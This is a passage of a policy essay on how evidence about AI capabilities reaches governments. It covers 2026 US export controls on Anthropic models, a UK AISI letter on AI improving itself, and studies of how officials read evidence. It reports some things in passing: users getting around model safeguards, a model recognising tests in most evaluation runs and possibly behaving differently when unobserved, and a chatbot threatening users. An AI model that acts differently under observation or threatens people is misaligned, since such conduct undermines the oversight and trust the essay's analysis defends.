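The American government responded more forcefully in June, and on weaker evidence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Governments normally use such controls to keep militarily useful goods, such as advanced computer chips, from foreign buyers they distrust.

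The government acted after a private company reported that users could get around the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic described the evidence as verbal and narrow. An official said the decision had not required review by other agencies. The controls ended on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

This counts as a commitment because it had legal force, and it was the fastest of the year. Three things probably made it easy. The Commerce Department could act without a new law. One company bore almost the whole cost, whereas limits on CFCs would have affected everyone who owned a refrigerator. And the department could reverse the decision within weeks if it turned out to be wrong. An official who thought the report was only moderately likely to be true could still have considered the controls worthwhile.

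Anthropic's own warnings may have added to officials' concern. In April the company had told the government that its newest model could attack the software that most computers run on. Officials who believed this had good reason to worry about any report that the safeguards on Anthropic's models could fail, and a reason to restrict the models.

If Anthropic described the evidence fairly, the process was poor. Other specialists cannot examine a spoken report, and the company it concerns can hardly answer it in detail. It also matters a great deal whether a safeguard fails only in one unusual situation, which may need a small repair, or fails for anybody who tries, which means it offers little protection. A review by other agencies could have shown which was the case, and the government had people who knew how to test models. The need for speed was a fair reason to act before testing, but the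 government should still have run the test afterwards.

Anthropic was not a neutral judge of the evidence either. In April it had described its model's capabilities in alarming terms, and in June it argued that a reported danger was limited. The two positions are consistent, since a model can be very capable and also well protected, but a company would also want customers and regulators to believe both.

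The end of the controls doesn't show who was right. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, officials may have decided that the report was weaker than they had thought, or the two sides may have reached an agreement. Lawfare places the episode in a wider pattern that includes an executive order from that month, which set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But companies that saw a competitor lose its two best products for eighteen days might not regard the system as voluntary.

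### AISI's letter of 29 November

AISI's tests of Mythos concerned hacking, but by the autumn AISI's directors were more worried about AI companies using AI to build their next models. If each generation of AI does more of the research behind the next, progress could speed up, and in the extreme case AI might improve itself without human involvement. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

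The directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, explained the danger to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Its clearest estimate was of how fast AI's hacking ability was growing. The length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still.

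Testers usually measure the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months, it would grow from one hour to eight hours in two years. If it doubled every five months, it would reach about 28 hours in the same period. An official with no knowledge of AI can see that the second trend leaves much less time to prepare.

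However, there is no obvious threshold to compare a doubling time with. Tizard knew what an aircraft could lift, and Dowding knew roughly how far away he needed to detect a bomber, but nobody has told ministers how long a task has to be before a model that can complete it becomes a national emergency.

The doubling times also did not measure the letter's main concern, which was whether people's ability to oversee and control AI was keeping pace with its capabilities. De Zoete and Burnikell had figures for how fast some capabilities were growing. For oversight and control, they relied on a judgment that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That judgment may well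 be right, but ministers had no figures to check it against.

The evidence that AI was already helping to build AI came largely from AI companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two examples. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company used AI, not how much it discovered with it. Anthropic's figure measures AI's contribution more directly, but it depends on what the company counts as leading work.

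AISI could at least test finished models itself, but this was getting harder too. Faisal reports that when AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model appeared to recognise in 85 per cent of runs that it might be in a test. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one, whereas the Heyford bomber in Watson-Watt's experiment reflected radio waves the same way whether or not it was being observed. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

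De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the automation of AI research would go, and they introduced their main conclusion, that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". On 30 November their institute, the AI Security Institute, also published a background paper. The *Technical primer* explains that people still set the research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

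### What Burnham did with the uncertainty

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told them about the letter and read out two passages, including both statements of uncertainty. Frisch and Peierls had also admitted what they did not know, and the admission did not stop officials from acting in either case.

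Some of the uncertainty still got lost. Between the two passages, Burnham added that it appeared to him that the prospect of self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript these are his own words, but The Straits Times attributed them to the letter. Burnham's office also quoted him as saying, without qualification, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". A reader of the news coverage could easily have thought AISI was surer than it was. Something similar happened in 1941, when Szilard passed on Ladenburg's message about German physicists.

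The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what Burnham promised. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
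- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

AISI would publish details of possible international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

These were unusually senior responses to a letter one day old, but none was legally binding on AI companies. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. The £500 million his office mentioned for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences came from a Budget the government had already presented. A bill to toughen cybersecurity rules was also under way. The new Cabinet committee did change how the government worked, though it will matter only if it leads to decisions.

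### Why the letter may not have been decisive

Burnham had several reasons to speak on Monday besides the letter received on Sunday, and some of them predated it. Prime ministers do not normally announce a diplomatic programme because of a letter they received the day before.

The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Investigations were continuing, but Burnham's office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham also gave the MPs the NCSC's statistic about November. The comparison was memorable, but he did not say how many reports there were, and organisations may have become quicker to report an attack or to suspect that AI was involved. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) extended the agency's warning to all organisations.

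The attack was the closest thing to a demonstration, though nobody had staged it. As with the ozone hole, officials could now see some of the harm for themselves. This explains some of Burnham's announcements very well, such as an urgent investigation, a review of every department's defences, and a promise to consider whether the new cybersecurity rules should cover government services. But an attack on a ministry's computers is not evidence that AI can improve itself, so it does not explain why he talked so much about self-improving AI.

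His conversations with AI companies explain this better. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. He told the committee that people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried". He had probably heard the letter's main argument from the heads of two of the companies it concerned before he read it.

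Burnham had also been moving in this direction for months. In September he said AI would top Britain's G20 agenda. The same month, he acknowledged in the Commons "risks to national security" from AI, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Two weeks before the hearing, the MP Liam Byrne's committee published a report that, according to Byrne, contained many of the principles Burnham then announced.

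Burnham's office said that he had asked AISI to publish the letter, but not whether he or his staff had asked AISI to write it. The timing suggests that they had at least discussed it. AISI is part of the government, Burnham had been talking to it in the preceding days, and the letter arrived just before a hearing at which he planned to speak about AI. His office published a long statement and the letter within about ten minutes of each other on Monday afternoon. A request from Downing Street would not make the letter less accurate, but it would mean that the one-day response shows how well officials had planned the announcement, not how quickly AISI persuaded them.

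Burnham credited AISI, the companies and other leaders. Most likely, the companies and the cyberattack made him want to speak, and the letter let him do so on the authority of a public body. Quoting civil servants is much safer for a politician than quoting the heads of two companies with products to sell. Sachs may have used Einstein's letter similarly, as a respectable reason to raise something he already believed.

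### Companies as interested messengers

AI companies took part in all of these episodes. Their heads met Sunak in 2023 and spoke to Burnham in 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, and a private company reported the weakness that led to the export controls. Even AISI's letter used evidence that companies had gathered about themselves.

This is partly unavoidable, because the companies know most about their own models. But they also have more to gain if people believe some things rather than others. A reputation for building the most powerful AI attracts customers and investors. Rules can hurt a company, or give it an advantage by hurting its competitors more. A company may therefore exaggerate a danger in one month and play it down in another, so officials can't correct for the bias by discounting every alarming claim.

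The companies' control over access is a bigger problem than their motives. In September AJ Bell relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If that is right, the company whose model had given AISI its most influential result in April could also prevent it from getting a result the next time. At the November hearing Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons for secrecy, such as to avoid helping attackers, but officials who see only what it chooses to show them are in roughly the position Perón was in before he sent Balseiro to the island.

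Burnham seems to have understood this. He suggested to the committee that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, where they could see more than the finished model. For the moment, he was asking the companies to agree to this arrangement.

A messenger's self-interest matters much less when the government can check the claim itself. In early December, the NSA called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the call followed private warnings from AI companies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

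The agencies had taken the companies seriously but had not repeated their claims at full strength. The NSA employs many mathematicians, who can check whether a mathematical argument is sound regardless of who sends it. No government has a comparable way to check whether AI led 26 per cent of the research at Anthropic in August, because Anthropic chose the definition, holds the records and used its own models to help produce the figure.

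## How to present AI capability evidence to officials

Historical cases rarely show exactly what persuaded an official, because the estimate, the messenger and the circumstances usually changed together. Researchers can separate these factors in experiments by giving different versions of the same message to randomly chosen officials and comparing what they do next. Several teams have done this with serving officials in the past decade. Only one of the experiments below was about AI. None involved secrecy or an emergency, so they are a better guide to how officials read evidence than to how governments behave in a crisis.

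### Getting attention and changing policy

In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, two political scientists worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all 7,300 or so US state legislators about AI (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). They sent six versions at random. Each version emphasised either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

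Schiff and Schiff measured legislators' engagement by counting clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Their 2023 journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that, compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. They treat the two as equally effective. Legislators were also equally interested in ethics and competition.

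A click shows that someone noticed a message, not that they believed it, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant. The percentages are also relative, so if very few people responded to the background email, a third more responses is still very few. The experiment supports opening a briefing with a concrete case, but it doesn't support leaving out the figures.

It is harder to test whether evidence changes what officials do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. The researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute presentation of research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose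 mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so inviting a mayor probably raised adoption by about four percentage points on average. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation might have worked just as well without the research. Still, this is good evidence that a short briefing can change policy more than a year later, at least when the policy is as cheap and simple as sending reminder letters.

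In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials to estimate how much a preschool programme would help children, then showed some of them the result of a real study. On average, these officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

### Large effects and uncertain ones

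An official can accept a finding and still misjudge how much it matters. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 American federal employees, many of them senior, for the most they would spend on each of six hypothetical programmes. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved the final goal or only a step towards it. The employees would spend only about twice as much on a programme that was ten times as effective.

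Changing the presentation helped. When two versions of a programme appeared side by side, employees were willing to spend nearly four times as much on one that was ten times as effective. A calculator that converted total cost into annual cost per person helped almost as much, although it added no new information. Only 13 per cent of the people invited took part, and no real money was at stake. Employees might have good reasons not to value a programme in strict proportion to its effects, but those reasons would not depend on how the programme was presented.

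AI testers can easily copy the side-by-side comparison by showing a new model's result next to its predecessor's on the same test. They can also convert a technical score into a unit officials already use, such as the hours a skilled person would need for the same task.

Uncertainty is harder to convey. Scientists usually express it as a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed government officials, aid staff and researchers, mostly at development-bank workshops. They asked people what effect they expected a programme to have, showed them new results with wider or narrower intervals, and asked again. People paid too little attention to the width of the interval and ended up too confident, with a range of likely values 31 per cent narrower than it should have been.

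The officials were no worse at this than the researchers. All the groups did better when Vivalt and Coville told them how many people a study had included, instead of giving the equivalent confidence interval. A minister will therefore probably understand how uncertain a result is better from "three successes in ten attempts" than from "30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65".

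Vivalt and Coville also found that people gave more weight to results that were better than expected. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this bias among Brazilian officials. If it exists, it could make ministers too ready to accept a reassuring safety test, but neither study involved people judging a danger.

The newest of these experiments is more worrying. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of hypothetical programmes, each with up to 15 facts about the evidence and the circumstances, and asked which, if either, they would recommend (*What policymakers want*, 2026). A large effect made them 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme than no effect did. Increasing the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 added only 3 points. Replacing a focus group with a randomised experiment, a far stronger method,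 added about 2 points, which could have been chance.

The employees also rated studies with large effects as more trustworthy, even though the researchers had assigned the effects at random. Fewer than 1% of the people contacted took part, so the sample may be unusual. But if other officials read evidence in the same way, a spectacular result from a poor test will persuade them about as well as the same result from a good one. Teller's desk-sized weapon would have benefited from this tendency. Anyone who wants officials to allow for a test's weaknesses has to explain plainly what those weaknesses mean for the decision.

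Wording also affected the choices, with large effects over 10 points more persuasive when expressed as percentage changes than as differences in percentage points. If a model's success rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent, a company could report an increase of 200 per cent or of 4 percentage points, whichever suited it. Giving both original rates avoids this problem.

Practical details also mattered. Political support raised recommendations by about 9 points compared with opposition, and low cost and a fit with existing procedures each added 5 to 6 points. When Toma and Bell asked federal employees what stopped them using evidence, one of the most common answers was that they were unsure how to act on it. Anyone writing a capability warning should therefore name the office that can act and state whether it already has the power and money to do so.

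### What ControlAI learned in Parliament

None of these experiments tested a private conversation with a politician, but García Martínez describes many in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez works for ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, and briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were MPs, and the rest came from the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

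More than four in five of the lawmakers were only slightly familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom dealt mainly with constituents, so hardly anyone in their offices had time to study AI. The lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask basic questions.

García Martínez did not expect parliamentarians to accept a claim about human extinction from a campaigner, so García Martínez showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories. Some replied that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez then pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to speak about the risks, and to company employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. Another parliamentarian was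 sure that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. García Martínez suggests answering assumptions like this with a question, such as whether boards always prevent harm.

The article recommends arguments that lawmakers can repeat, because they will have to explain their position to colleagues and constituents. One is that AI is "grown, not built," meaning that engineers do not write a model's abilities line by line, so they cannot look up why it behaves as it does. A reader of the version the author posted on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia passed on similar advice from civil servants, which was to make one key point, or two at most.

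One in three of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. That is impressive for such a strongly worded statement, but it does not show which part of the briefing worked, or whether the briefing was necessary. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, some may have been worried already, and there was no comparison group. A politician also risks much less by signing a statement than by voting for a law that companies oppose.

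Briefings on AI capabilities could be tested in a randomised trial. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes working with an American state legislature to randomly assign information about bills and see whether it changed legislators' positions. The Niskanen Center also describes research on the US Congress by the political scientist Christian Fong, who found that when legislators joined a new committee, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. If this holds for AI, thoroughly briefing one respected committee member may achieve more than quickly briefing ten others.

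García Martínez expected large differences between the parties but found that a lawmaker's background usually mattered more. That may not be true elsewhere, and it may change. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, studies partisan triggers in American AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan.

### How much evidence should come before action

However clear a briefing is, officials must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this question in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He then asked three scholars to organise a report on what a sound approach would be.

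*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can draw evidence from simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as from harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage.

The British government acted on such a prediction in 1941, but it could rely on established physics. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe methods for evaluating AI as new and improvised, without the rigour expected in older fields. A projection about AI therefore deserves less confidence than the MAUD Committee's estimate of a bomb's power, but it may still justify inexpensive precautions.

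Bommasani and colleagues' historical comparisons are mainly about who holds the evidence. Tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies had internal studies of climate change. In both cases, outsiders had to make decisions without information that the industry had. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of doing the same, but they recommend more disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside testing, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

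Casper and colleagues worry more about delay. They argue that waiting for evidence steers attention towards dangers that are easy to measure and that companies are willing to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published what had caused them. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

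They distinguish between rules that limit what a developer may do with an AI system and rules about how the developer works, such as requirements to register a model or report an accident. They argue that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a limit, but is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

Others worry that governments will act on weak evidence and get it wrong. An international scientific report that Bommasani and colleagues quote describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave no time to respond. In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from AI mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm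 Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kind of regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing computers.

Casado's point about marginal risk is sound, even though his firm invests in technology companies. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend assessing marginal risk. A finding that a model can explain a dangerous technique matters much less if a search engine can do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against claims such as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but weaker against capability evaluations, because testers can count how often a model succeeds.

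Early action can also be hard to reverse. Once a government has set up a licensing office, the companies that have learned to satisfy it may be glad that newcomers must do the same. Casper and colleagues accept that reporting rules could lead to stricter ones, but argue that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. Their argument is good for a simple register of models but weaker for demanding rules such as compulsory outside testing, which require money and time from the start.

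Both sides agree that limits on what developers may do need stronger evidence than paperwork requirements do. Casper and colleagues accept this, although they criticise an earlier essay, also led by Bommasani, which said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They complain that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The two sides disagree about measures in between, such as delaying a model's release until an outside body has tested it. Messengers can avoid much of this dispute by saying which kind of measure they want and by not presenting evidence for more testing as evidence for a ban.

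### Where the old cases stop helping

Most of the best-documented past warnings were about the atomic bomb, and AI differs from the bomb in ways that affect how officials should use the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the same differences appear repeatedly in them. AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Governments also agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

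Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because we learn something from seeing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress that inspecting software is much harder than tracking uranium. Comparing how officials responded to warnings is probably safer than copying nuclear policies, because the technology has changed more than the ministers, who are still busy and still depend on expert advice. But three parts of the old warnings do not apply well to AI.

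One difficulty is choosing a threshold. An aircraft could either lift an atomic bomb or not, but the success rate that matters for an AI model depends on who is using it. A criminal who can try again may be satisfied with three successes in ten, while a hospital could not rely on a system that fails so often. Lawmakers sometimes base the threshold on a model's cost or the amount of computing used to build it instead. Casper and colleagues defend this for reporting rules, where a mistake means little more than unnecessary paperwork, but agree that neither measure tracks danger closely.

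Developers have also set their own thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues quote Google's 2025 statement that one of its Gemini models had reached an "early warning" level for its ability to help with serious cyberattacks. That result is more informative than the model's cost, but Google chose the threshold and ran the test. An official who receives such a result should ask whether anyone outside the company thinks the threshold is set at the right level.

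Another difference is that findings about AI capabilities go out of date quickly. The critical mass of uranium was the same in 1945 as in 1940, and only the estimates changed. An AI test describes one model, and a better one may appear within months. At the pace AISI reported in its November letter, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete more than doubles in half a year. A minister who reads a six-month-old briefing could be badly out of date without knowing it. Hatz similarly suggests that the most relevant historical comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

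The third is independence. Any competent physicist could check the Frisch–Peierls memorandum by hand, and several universities could measure uranium's properties themselves. AISI cannot build its own copy of a company's model, so it needs the company's permission to test it. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI and checked which ones Britain had. Britain had an institute to do the testing but none of the other 14 measures, which included compulsory model registration and compulsory outside risk assessments.

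AI evidence has one advantage over the older kind, which is that testers with access to a model can usually repeat an experiment within days, change one condition and count the results. The MAUD Committee had no comparable option because it could not test a bomb on a small scale. Officials who doubt a finding about AI can therefore reasonably ask for more trials before they make an expensive decision.

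### A worked example: three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The following note is an invented example of how AISI might have reported this result to a minister that month.

> Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed every step of a simulated attack on a company's computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI had tested before succeeded at all. Serious attacks have until now needed rare skills, and a model that can carry one out from start to finish could put them within reach of many more criminals. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, which could be as low as 7 per cent or as high as 65 per cent. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI does not know whether the model could break into an organisation with good security. AISI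 ran the test itself, using access that Anthropic provided. AISI asks you to do two things this week: write to large businesses urging them to check their basic protections, and approve a further test of 30 attempts against a defended network. It is not asking you to restrict the model. If all 30 attempts fail, the model's success rate against defences like these is probably below 12 per cent, and the advice to businesses can stay as it is. If any succeed, AISI will bring you options for protecting essential services. This note expires after three months, or sooner if a more capable model appears.

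The note is about 250 words long and makes one main point, which a minister could repeat to a colleague. It leaves out AISI's 73 per cent score on shorter hacking exercises, which supports the same conclusion but would give the minister another number to remember. It also leaves out the average of 22 completed steps out of 32, which is easy to misread. Both figures belong in a technical appendix for the minister's advisers. Frisch and Peierls divided their memorandum in much the same way.

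The range of 7 to 65 per cent is an exact 95 per cent confidence interval. If the true success rate were 7 per cent, a model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only about one time in forty. If it were 65 per cent, three or fewer successes would be about equally rare. Rates between these are reasonably compatible with AISI's result of three successes in ten attempts. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to 21 to 40 per cent, so extra attempts are worth running if the decision depends on the rate.

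The first request, to check basic protections, is sensible whether the model succeeds 7 or 65 per cent of the time. A minister considering restrictions on the model would need to know much more, especially how it performs against defenders.

The comparison with earlier models is weaker than it looks. Suppose a previous model also made ten attempts and failed every time. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them, the newer one would have all three about one time in ten by chance. Zero successes in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 31 per cent. The appendix should therefore say how many attempts each earlier model made and how many steps it completed, since counting steps shows gradual progress that counting only complete attacks misses.

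The limits of the test come before the requests because of what Spohn and colleagues found. A minister impressed by the headline may assume that the test was realistic, so the minister needs to read early on that the network had no defenders. The sentence about access is there for a similar reason, to make clear that AISI did not simply repeat Anthropic's claim and that the test still depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

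Stating in advance what would change the advice makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The 12 per cent figure is the upper end of the exact interval for no successes in 30 attempts. If the second test produced no successes, a careful adviser would tell the minister that this does not prove safety, since a criminal could attack hundreds of companies and a more skilful user might get better results from the same model.

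No one has tested whether a note like this works better than an ordinary briefing. AISI could test this cheaply by giving one group of officials this version and another group a version with the limits at the end. It could then ask both groups whether the model can break into a well-defended bank, counting "nobody knows yet" as the correct answer.
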